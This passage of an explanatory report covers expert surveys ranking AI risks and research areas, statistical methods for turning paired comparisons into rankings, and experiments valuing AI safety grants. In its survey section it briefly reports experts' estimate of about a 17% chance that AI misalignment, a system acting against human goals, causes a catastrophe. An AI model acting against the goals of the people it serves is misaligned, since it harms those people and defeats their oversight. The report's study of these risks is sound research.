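The MIT results were similar. Experts gave AI misalignment, where a system acts against human goals, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and governance failure, where regulation doesn't keep up with AI, about 14%. False information got a lower chance, 12.8%, but it made the top five for mean severity and the other two did not. The experts who rated it must have put more of their points on mid-level harm. A funder worried about mass deaths would do better to rank the risks by their chance of catastrophe, though those estimates are also uncertain.

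### What mitigations would change

In the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for all 24 risks. That is a narrow range for such different problems, and some experts may have lowered all their severity ratings by about the same amount.

The chance of catastrophe changed more unevenly:

| Risk | No new measures | With mitigations | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
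| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The survey didn't ask about tractability, and these reductions are an uncertain measure of it. Saeri and colleagues warn that there are other explanations. Work on some risks may already be under way, and a risk that starts higher can fall further.

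A higher starting point can't explain everything in the table, though. Competitive dynamics started below power centralisation and ended well below it. Experts seem to have thought that ordinary policy could slow a race between developers more easily than it could spread power. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also well placed to capture its benefits.

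Even so, a funder can't work out from these reductions how much risk a grant would remove, because the experts didn't know how much the imagined efforts would cost.

Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%, at 12% and 11%. Every other risk stayed above 5%.

### Different experts for different risks

Each risk had its own group of raters, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, which makes the risks hard to compare. For example, raters gave both environmental harm and dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations. But the 34 people who rated environmental harm and the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities may have had different ideas of what counts as likely.

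Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. This would not affect the ranking if all experts exaggerated their own risk by the same amount, but it could if experts on environmental harm exaggerated more than experts on fraud. Asking every expert to rate the same two or three risks, as well as their own, would have let the team compare the groups and adjust for such differences.

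How people were recruited may also have affected the ratings. The team invited 826 experts directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 or so of the 272 respondents, two in five, came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. All respondents needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Still, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation.

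Most of the panel lived in North America or Europe. Only nine members worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, so the results are weak evidence of how staff at those companies see the risks.

### What happened between rounds

In later rounds, the MIT team showed its experts charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of them. The experts read some of this, because in several comments they argue with other experts. One expert complained that colleagues overlooked how often users deliberately push a chatbot into producing toxic content.

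Saeri and colleagues report the final answers, but not how much these changed between rounds. The extra rounds added little beyond the comments if the averages barely changed. If the averages changed a lot, a funder would want to know whether new arguments had persuaded people or they had simply moved towards the majority. The data are public, so other researchers could look into this.

Even a small change between rounds would be hard to interpret because the team filled in each person's earlier answers in advance to save time. Experts could have left those answers unchanged because they were confident in them or because they were tired. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

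### The risks that worried experts most

When all the experts chose the risks that concerned them most, 23.5% chose power centralisation, which came second to weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, which tied for fourth. If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them on average. The leading risks were chosen clearly more often than that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts didn't choose even the most popular one.

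Power centralisation, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked in the top five for both concern and severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five only for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that people choosing among risks outside their field may pick whichever comes to mind most easily. But overreliance may also cause harms that the severity scale leaves out. The study's description of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers loneliness or damaged relationships, so an expert who thought these were the main danger had no obvious place to record that.

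The low severity rank is therefore weak evidence that overreliance does little harm. A funder could be more confident about the three risks that ranked high on both questions, since their high ranks don't depend on one way of asking.

### Harm from AI, or harm that would happen anyway

Slattery (2026), one of the MIT team, presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks, and experts might connect it with every danger just because people are starting to use it for almost everything. The post shows no reply to this comment.

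At least one expert had raised a similar problem during the study. Some formulas for estimating kidney function work less well for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths or to compare them with the deaths under the most plausible alternative. If that alternative were an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, the formula would cause fewer extra deaths than the total count.

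The ranking could change depending on whether experts rate the total risk or only the risk that AI adds. Suppose they put the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 21%, but it would have been 15% without AI, so AI adds 6 percentage points. If the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 17%, AI adds all 17 points, because the risk wouldn't exist without it. Cyberattacks then rank above misalignment by total risk but below it by added risk. Added risk is usually the better guide for a funder whose grants make AI models safer, since safer models don't prevent attacks that people would carry out without AI.

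The probabilities also look very high when combined. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. If they overlapped almost completely, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined estimate, and they caution against inferring one because the risks are probably connected. Asking experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe would have shown whether their separate answers were consistent with their overall view.

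Saeri and colleagues nevertheless compare their 10% level with limits from other fields, such as American dam safety, and conclude that many of the risks would count as intolerable. The comparison relies heavily on the numbers, which they acknowledge are summaries of expert beliefs that nobody has calibrated against real events.

### Where the two surveys agree

The MIT list rates risks and the IAPS list rates research areas, but the two overlap. The MIT experts rated dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, among the most severe risks. The IAPS experts gave high promise ratings to tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and deception, which measure many of the same abilities. According to IAPS, an earlier survey on governance practices, by Schuett and colleagues in 2023, also favoured evaluations of dangerous capabilities. These results support funding such evaluations, at least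 as a starting point, though people from the same research community may have answered more than one of the surveys.

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity and second for concern in the MIT study. The IAPS list included research on preventing AI from concentrating power, but too few experts rated it to give it a promise score. A funder who relied on IAPS alone might overlook this risk.

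Some surveys measure concern about AI without ranking the risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This finding doesn't help a funder choose between research on pathogens and research on deception.

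## Turning paired comparisons into a ranking

IAPS and Saeri et al. could rank their items by averaging the ratings. Paired comparisons need more work, because each answer covers only two items and most raters see only some of the pairs. The organiser has to find the set of scores for the whole list that best fits all the answers.

### Better-or-worse answers

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to do this in 1927. In Thurstone's model, a rater's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and the rater picks whichever item seems greater at that moment. If the curves for two items overlap a lot, raters will often disagree about them. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the formula:

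P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ((μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>) / √(σ<sub>i</sub>² + σ<sub>j</sub>²))

Here μ is the average impression of an item, σ is how much that impression varies, and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out in 1952, is simpler to calculate. It gives each item a positive strength *w*:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *w*<sub>i</sub> / (*w*<sub>i</sub> + *w*<sub>j</sub>)

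Suppose 15 of 20 raters think risk A is more severe than risk B. The estimated probability that A wins is 75%, so the odds are 3 to 1, and in the Bradley-Terry model A's strength is three times B's. In Thurstone's model, the same answers put the two averages 0.67 standard deviations apart. The two models usually produce very similar rankings. With only 20 raters, the estimate is rough in either model. A 95% interval for the probability runs from about 51% to 91%, so the true odds could be nearly even or as high as 10 to 1.

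With three or more items, the answers rarely fit together exactly. Suppose the raters also compare B with C and A with C:

| Pair | Raters who chose the first item | Number the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15 of 20 | 14.1 |
| B and C | 12 of 20 | 11.1 |
| A and C | 14 of 20 | 14.9 |

The first two rows imply odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1 for A over C, but the raters' direct answers give only 2.3 to 1. The organiser chooses the strengths that make the whole set of answers most likely, here 2.94 for A, 1.24 for B and 1 for C. These strengths predict the right total number of wins for each item (29, 17 and 14), though not the exact result for each pair.

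Both models assume that the items have a single underlying order. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption fails for cycles like rock–paper–scissors, where no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. Raters might produce a cycle if they thought about deaths when comparing pathogens with cyberattacks, likelihood when comparing cyberattacks with deception, and whether the harm could be undone when comparing deception with pathogens. The models would still produce a ranking, so the organiser should check whether any pair's predicted results are far from the raters' actual answers.

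### Why winning more often doesn't mean doing more harm

If A's strength is three times B's, raters choose A three times as often as B, but A wouldn't necessarily do three times as much harm. Suppose 20 raters all know from accident records that one risk kills 110 people a year and another kills 100. All 20 would choose the first, though it is only 10% worse. Now suppose 12 raters think an AI-designed pathogen would be a thousand times worse than a cyberattack, and 8 think it would be slightly less bad. The odds of a rater choosing the pathogen are only 1.5 to 1, though most raters think it would be a thousand times worse.

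The estimated gap can also grow without any change in the risks. If new evidence helps raters agree that A is worse than B, A will win more often, even if the evidence shows that the difference in harm is smaller than they thought. A funder can therefore use the scores to order the items, but shouldn't divide money in proportion to them.

Unanimous answers cause another problem. If A beats B five times out of five, the estimate that best fits this result is a 100% chance of A winning, which implies an infinite gap between A and B. The gap is also infinite when every item in one group always beats every item outside it, however many items there are. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, calls such an estimate a faithful summary of the mathematics but rarely a satisfactory prediction. Unanimous answers are common in small panels.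 Even if each of five raters had only an 80% chance of choosing A, all five would choose it about a third of the time.

One remedy is to add a small, equal number of imaginary wins to each side of every pair. The organiser can choose that number by deciding how much a single real win should count. If one win should imply a 75% chance of winning again, Glickman's formula gives half a win for each side. Five wins to none then becomes 5.5 to 0.5, or odds of 11 to 1. If one win should imply a 99% chance, the same five answers give odds of 491 to 1. The order stays the same, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the organiser's choice.

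Glickman also describes a "phantom player", an imaginary item of fixed strength. Every real item gets a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss against it. This keeps the scores finite too, and gives them a common reference point.

### Fitting ratio judgements

To learn how much greater one item is than another, the organiser has to ask for ratios. The statistician Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, describes a simple way to combine them. Each item has a value *v* in the rater's mind, and each stated ratio is the true ratio of two values multiplied by some error. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

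log(stated ratio of *i* to *j*) = log *v*<sub>i</sub> − log *v*<sub>j</sub> + noise

The organiser sets one item's value to 1 and finds the other values by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. The calculation uses logarithms, so answers that are too high or too low by a factor of two count as errors of the same size.

Suppose a rater says that A is 10 times as severe as B, that B is 5 times as severe as C, and that A is 20 times as severe as C. The first two answers imply that A is 50 times as severe as C, which is 2.5 times the rater's direct answer. Least squares spreads this mismatch equally over the three answers. The cube root of 2.5 is about 1.36, so the first two ratios shrink by a factor of 1.36 and the third grows by the same factor:

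| Ratio | Rater's answer | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 7.4 |
| B to C | 5 | 3.7 |
| A to C | 20 | 27 |

The fitted ratios are consistent, since 7.4 × 3.7 is about 27. If C's value is 1, then B's is 3.7 and A's is about 27.

Taking the geometric mean of the ratios implied by each pair of answers also gives 27. Any two of the three answers are enough to work out every ratio. The first two make A 50 times C, while either of the other combinations includes the direct answer and makes it 20 times. The geometric mean of 50, 20 and 20 is the cube root of 20,000, or about 27. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) proves that, for any number of items, as long as the comparisons connect them all, the least-squares solution is the geometric mean of the solutions from every minimal set of comparisons that links the whole list.

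The method works only if every item has a positive value. It therefore suits rating the severity of risks, but not rating the value of research that might do more harm than good, because a rater couldn't express a negative value as a ratio to the value of a useful project.

Raters could also give a range, such as "between 5 and 50 times". Moss shows how to give less weight to comparisons a rater is unsure about, but doubts that ranges are worth the extra effort, because the organiser can estimate a rater's uncertainty from how consistent their single-number answers are with each other.

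### Measuring a rater's inconsistency

Moss measures a rater's inconsistency by the residual standard deviation, which is the typical size of the differences (residuals) between the rater's answers and the fitted ratios. In the example, each answer differs from its fitted ratio by a factor of 1.36, or 0.305 in natural logarithms. The organiser squares the three differences, sums them to get 0.28, and divides by the number of answers minus the number of values estimated (3 − 2 = 1). The square root is 0.53, so a typical answer is off by a factor of about 1.7. If the rater had said 50 instead of 20, the score would have been zero.

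A few odd answers can make a rater look much less reliable. When Moss fitted the model to ratio judgements from six researchers, five had error scores between 0.86 and 1.04, and the sixth had a score of 2.22, which means typical errors of more than ninefold. After Moss removed four of the sixth rater's answers, that score fell to 0.87. An organiser should therefore look at the individual residuals before deciding that a rater is unreliable. Moss also suggests robust regression, which gives outliers less weight.

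The inconsistency score also depends on how large a rater's ratios are. If one rater's answers were the squares of another's, with 100 in place of 10 and 25 in place of 5, the first rater's score would be twice as high, even though both would rank the items identically. A low score doesn't prove that a rater is accurate, since someone who is consistently wrong about a risk can still score zero.

Moss advises against asking raters to be as consistent as they can. A rater who remembers answering "10 times" and "5 times" could multiply them and answer "50 times" to the last question. That answer would add no information, because it only repeats the first two. If the rater had exaggerated both, the final estimate would include the full exaggeration, yet the inconsistency score would still be zero. An independent answer of "20 times" would worsen the score but lower the estimate from 50 to 27.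 Multiplying earlier answers would also make the result depend on the order of the questions.

Sempere (2021), in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, sees some benefit in showing raters their inconsistencies so that they can reconsider. An organiser can do this and still keep a record of the inconsistencies by collecting all the answers first and saving the originals when raters revise them. Sempere also suggests repeating the exercise with the same person later, which would show how much their answers vary when they no longer remember the first ones.

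### Linking every item to the others

A chain of comparisons must connect every item to every other. Suppose one group of experts compares only cyber risks and the other compares only biological risks. Their answers would fit just as well if every biological risk were a thousand times worse, so the organiser couldn't rank the combined list. This problem arises whether experts say only which of two risks is worse or also estimate how many times worse it is.

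A single link between the groups makes a ranking possible, but every comparison between the groups then depends on that one answer. If a rater overstates it by a factor of three, every ratio between a biological and a cyber risk will be three times too high. The inconsistency score won't reveal the mistake, because no other answer bears on it, so the fitted ratio will match it exactly. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, show mathematically that two tightly connected groups with one link between them are a poor design, and that the problem gets worse as the list gets longer.

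They also show that the organiser doesn't need to use every pair. For a given number of answers, errors grow at the same rate with a sparse network as with all the pairs, provided the sparse network's links are well spread across the list. The organiser could compare each item with several others chosen at random, then check that plenty of links connect different kinds of risk. The network should also contain loops, like the triangle in the example, because inconsistencies can't be detected without them.

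### Asking fewer questions

At half a minute per question, comparing every pair would take more than two hours for the 24 MIT risks and more than 45 hours for the 105 IAPS research areas. The table shows how far different methods reduce the number of questions:

| Method | Questions for 24 items | Questions for 105 items |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 276 | 5,460 |
| Ten comparisons per item | at least 120 | at least 525 |
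| Merge sort | at most 89 | at most 608 |
| Best–worst choices from sets of four | 36–48 sets | 158–210 sets |
| Comparison with one reference item | 23 | 104 |

Many projects randomly select some of the pairs and divide them among the raters. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons from different fields and found that ten comparisons per item were generally enough for a reliable scale. If 20 experts shared the work for the MIT list, each would have to answer only about six to twelve questions. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested a similar reduction on 50 paintings. An AI model judged all 1,225 pairs, and scores recalculated from random selections of 612 had a correlation of 0.986 with the full ranking. Human raters may be less consistent than the model, so this is only a rough guide to how many pairs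 an organiser can leave out.

Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, suits a single rater who has to rank everything. It splits the list into small groups, sorts them, and then merges them in pairs. For example, a rater might already have put pathogens above fraud, and deception above bias. To merge these two lists, the rater first compares the top items, pathogens and deception. If the rater ranks pathogens higher, they go first, and the rater then compares deception with fraud. If deception ranks higher, it goes second, and the rater only has to compare fraud with bias. The rater doesn't need to compare pathogens with bias, because pathogens already rank above deception, and deception above bias.

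Sempere built a web tool that uses merge sort and asks the rater for a ratio between two items at each step. Because it skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones, a rater cannot say that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This keeps the order consistent but hides mistakes, and one careless answer can put an item far from where it belongs. The sizes of the ratios can still conflict. In one of Sempere's examples, ratios of about 50 and 100 implied a combined ratio of 5,000, but the direct comparison gave 1,000.

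In a best–worst choice, the rater sees a set of items, usually four, and picks the highest and the lowest. If A is highest and D lowest, the organiser learns that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. The simplest score for an item is the percentage of times raters chose it as highest minus the percentage of times they chose it as lowest. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) report in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that an organiser needs about 1.5 to 2 sets for each item on the list. Raters have to keep four items in mind at once, though, which could be hard if each is a complicated risk.

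Comparing everything with one reference item takes the fewest questions. As Sempere notes, it is simpler than comparing different pairs, but the results may depend on the choice of reference item, and there are no loops to expose inconsistent answers. Using two reference items, one mild and one severe, would solve part of this problem. For 24 risks, a rater would compare each of the other 22 with both references, and the references with each other, for a total of 45 questions and 22 triangles to check for inconsistency.

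### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

A funder may not need a full ranking. If there is money for 10 of 105 research areas, the order of the bottom 50 doesn't matter, and asking experts to compare two of them wastes their time. Adaptive methods use the answers so far to choose the next question.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) introduces such a method for picking the best few items on a small budget. It combines comparisons with quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Early on, ratings can separate the promising items from the weak ones, while a random comparison might pair two items that have no chance of being chosen. Comparisons become more useful later, when there are several good items left for the last places. In simulations, the method chose better items than the few existing alternatives, but Goldberger and Rudi haven't yet shown how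 well it works with real experts.

Adaptive selection can make the results look more reliable than they are. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from error. Simulations had already shown inflated reliability when Vitello and Bramley (2017) tested for it with real essays in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. The adaptive exercise had an apparent reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 when software chose the pairs at random. But the adaptive scores were slightly worse at predicting the pupils' results in other English assessments, so the extra reliability was almost certainly not real.

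One likely reason is that early luck affects which pairs come next. An item that wins its first few comparisons by chance will mostly face other early winners and may never meet the weaker items that could have exposed the mistake. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, add that the usual reliability figure can also be too high when raters have different ideas of what they are judging. Experts comparing AI risks could easily differ in this way, with one thinking of deaths and another of damage to democracy.

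### The case for comparisons

Several experiments have found that people make fewer mistakes when they compare things than when they score them. Shah and colleagues ran seven on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger one. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors in the same way:

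| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
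| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so those figures show how often people disagreed. Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task, but the advantage was small for rating taglines, which is probably the task most similar to judging the importance of research.

A comparison also carries less information than a score, so Shah and colleagues checked how well five people's answers could recover the true values in three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three. For city distances, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.55 from comparisons and only 0.09 from scores. Comparisons also gave better estimates of the actual distances and pitches, but scores were slightly better for estimating the number of spelling mistakes.

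Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst choices with a nine-point rating scale by asking people how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. They split each method's answers in half and checked how closely the two resulting rankings matched. With about 32,000 answers in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst choices reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. The difference was much larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

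Part of the trouble with the scale was that people changed their rating 37% of the time when they rated the same term again, minutes or days later. However, Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a best–worst choice among four terms as one answer, the same as a rating of a single term. They didn't measure the mental effort each took, so the 30% figure probably overstates how much work an organiser would save.

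Comparisons also seem to help when AI models do the judging. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models judged six possible replies in each of 300 situations. Their judgements correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly and at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. To reach a correlation of 0.8, an organiser would need about seven separate scores per reply but only 1.6 comparisons. Comparisons matched the majority of human raters only somewhat more often, 73% of the time against 63% to 69% for separate scores, so much of the extra agreement between the models didn't bring them closer to people's views.

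*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people were also faster and agreed more with each other when comparing image captions than when rating them. But *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found signs that ratings and comparisons differ more on subjective tasks, such as judging taglines, than on objective ones. Choosing one method over the other could therefore change the ranking of AI risks as well as its reliability.

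### The case for ratings

Critics argue that comparisons look good because organisers collect so many of them. In schools, many judges usually compare each essay, while only one examiner marks it. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested this with 150 essays that 17 examiners had marked in the ordinary way. For each pair from an earlier comparison exercise, they declared the winner to be the essay with the higher mark from one examiner. These artificial comparisons predicted pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as the real ones did, so putting two essays side by side had not improved the examiners' judgement.

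The benefit came from combining many judgements and from statistically correcting for differences between strict and generous judges. When Benton and Gallacher adjusted ordinary marks for strictness, randomly paired comparisons lost nearly half of their advantage over a single examiner. The comparisons took about as much time as having three examiners mark every essay, but predicted other results only as well as two examiners' marks did.

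Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, made the contest fairer by simplifying the ratings. Markers placed each essay in a broad level for content and another for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within the level. This took 3.1 minutes per essay, while comparing two essays took 3.7 minutes. The results for 150 essays were:

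| Method | Judgements per essay | Total hours | Reliability | Correlation with a similar essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ratings | 2 | 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Broad ratings | 3 | 23 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Paired comparisons | 6 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Paired comparisons | 10 | 46 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Paired comparisons | 18.7 | 85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

For the same amount of time, broad ratings did better on both measures. Three ratings per essay predicted pupils' other work as well as ten comparisons did, in half the time. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each method used different essays, the reliability figures aren't strictly comparable, and the differences in prediction weren't statistically significant. But it shows that an organiser shouldn't assume comparisons are more efficient.

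Reading time may explain much of the conflict between these studies and the earlier ones. In the exercise that Benton and Gallacher analysed, judges took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays totalling about 1,000 words. Reading them takes roughly that long, so choosing the better one added little time. A rater has to read only one essay to mark it, so comparisons lose much of their speed advantage. In some of Shah and colleagues' tasks, such as judging circles or photographs, people could take in each item at a glance, so looking at a second one took little extra time. The spelling task doesn't fit this explanation as well, because people had to read whole paragraphs, yet comparing them took only about a quarter as long as counting the mistakes. They may have been skimming, since they got 40% of the comparisons wrong.

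If reading time is the main reason, comparisons should work well for a list of familiar risks, each with a one-line description. Ratings from several people may work better for long research proposals, unless raters can read each proposal once and then compare many pairs from memory. The essay markers also had years of experience with a common standard. Experts on AI risk have no such standard, so they may differ more in how strictly they rate, a problem that comparisons avoid.

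However, paired comparisons can't show whether any item is good enough to fund. If all 105 research areas were a waste of money, one would still rank first. Even exact ratios wouldn't help, because a project could be 50 times as valuable as another and still be worth very little. To relate the ranking to actual value, the organiser needs ratings for at least a few items, or a reference item whose value is known.

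Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few questions with known answers before choosing one. Few such questions exist for AI risks, but a small trial could still measure how long each method takes and how often experts give the same answer when asked again a week later.

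## What happened when researchers compared safety grants and proposals

Several people have tried these methods on real research works, safety grants and research proposals. Nobody knew the true value of the items, so the trials could only measure whether each rater was consistent and whether raters agreed with each other.

### Six researchers and 15 research works

In March 2022, Sempere asked six researchers to compare 15 works with the merge-sort tool, giving a ratio for each comparison (*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, 2022). The researchers worked in effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and Sempere expected them to influence several million dollars of grants over time. The works ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded information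 theory. Each person spent one to two hours on the task.

The six ranked the works fairly similarly, with a few exceptions. For example, Linch Zhang was the only one who thought Zhang's own forum question was quite valuable.

The researchers disagreed widely about how much more valuable the best works were than the worst. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable work to be about 130,000 times as valuable as the least valuable, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Gavin Leech's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

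Individual raters also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These answers imply that the first work is 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but Yagudin's direct answer was 33. Leech tried hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but one of Leech's gaps was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 another way.

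Sempere had hoped to use the combined values as a best guess at the truth. Forecasters could then predict how the group would value a new project, and funders could pay accordingly. After seeing the answers, Sempere wanted better ways to collect and combine judgements before trying this.

The question was part of the trouble, because some participants weren't sure whether "value" meant everything that followed from a work, only what would not have happened without it, or the work's fair share of the credit. Zhang said afterwards that the difference a work makes often depends on a few specific events, such as whether a report led one funder to make a better decision. Without thinking about those events at length, Zhang had very little intuition for the answer.

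### Why similar orders can hide large differences

Moss reanalysed the six sets of answers and measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which equals 1 when two raters give every item the same value. It falls when raters order the items differently or one spreads the values more widely. Using the logarithms of the values, Moss got 0.70 for the whole group, which Moss found impressive. For pairs of raters, the coefficient ranged from 0.40 (Moorhouse and Leech) to 0.91 (Leech and Yagudin).

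The table puts these results beside each rater's inconsistency. The last column averages Moss's figures for the five pairs that include the rater.

| Rater | Inconsistency score | Typical error in one answer | Average concordance with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla | 0.86 | 2.4 times | 0.75 |
| Yagudin | 0.87 | 2.4 times | 0.75 |
| Zhang | 0.87 | 2.4 times | 0.71 |
| Gooen | 0.93 | 2.5 times | 0.71 |
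| Moorhouse | 1.04 | 2.8 times | 0.51 |
| Leech | 2.22 | 9.2 times | 0.68 |

Moorhouse was almost as consistent as most of the group but agreed least with the other raters. Leech had by far the worst inconsistency score, mainly because of four odd answers, yet was one of the two raters who agreed most with each other. Dropping the least consistent rater would therefore have removed Leech and kept Moorhouse, whose values differed most from the rest.

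Even raters who agree perfectly on the order can want to fund different things. Suppose two raters value three works like this:

| Work | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The logarithms of the two raters' scores are perfectly correlated, but their concordance is only 0.6. If the best work costs as much as 100 works like the middle one, Rater 1 would buy the 100 middling works, because Rater 1 values them at 100 in total and the best work at only 10. Rater 2 would buy the best work, because Rater 2 values it at 1,000. A funder who saw only the two rankings could not tell that the raters disagreed.

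The wide ranges may reflect real beliefs about research as well as careless answers. In the comments on Sempere's post, Hauke Hillebrandt cited an argument that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within one field. Leech replied that a gap of 11 orders of magnitude was easy to explain, because a short wiki entry on the list had 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, dealt with an issue 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points, for a combined factor of 10<sup>11</sup>.

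Leech's reasoning is easy to follow, but it assumes value rises in proportion to each factor. If ten times as many new points made a work only three times as valuable, the last factor would shrink from 1,000 to 27. Multiplying also compounds mistakes. If three factors are each three times too large, the answer is 27 times too large.

The list itself probably helped the raters agree. Almost anyone would rank Shannon's paper above a forum comment, and such easy pairs raise the concordance. Funders usually choose among applications that have already passed a first screening, where the differences are smaller and harder to see.

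### Valuing the same grants in two ways

Later in 2022, Sempere gave six people a list closer to what a funder faces, as described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Four of the participants had taken part in the first experiment. Sempere chose grants from 2018 because some information about how they had turned out was available by 2022.

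The post refers to nine grants but lists only eight, worth about $4 million in total. The missing one is probably a grant to Michael Cohen and Dmitri Krasheninnikov, which appears in the results. Most of that money went to university research and fellowships, and some to policy seminars and smaller organisations.

Participants estimated how much good each grant had done that wouldn't have happened without it. They gave ranges, such as "10 to 100 times as valuable", that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. They did this by two methods:

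- **Paired ratios:** they compared grants two at a time in the same tool as before.
- **A tree of comparisons:** they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.

In many cases, the two ranges one person gave for the same grant did not overlap. For example, one method might give 10 to 100 and the other 500 to 1,000. If both were accurate 90% ranges with independent errors of the same size, they would fail to overlap only about 2% of the time, so the participants were much too sure of their answers. Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow, though some people may have been estimating a grant's average expected value, which would justify a narrower range.

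Participants then saw their two sets of estimates side by side and gave a best guess. One participant assigned 71% of the value to a single grant, for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, and 21% to the next best. Many others also put most of the value on one grant and thought several were close to worthless. Participants disagreed about whether some grants had done harm.

About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, and everyone divided roughly 100 units of value among them. Some found this easier than comparing pairs. Different people's ranges now mostly overlapped. These were the six ranges for the Oxford grant:

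| Participant | Range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 48 to 90 |
| 3 | −16 to 54 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 |
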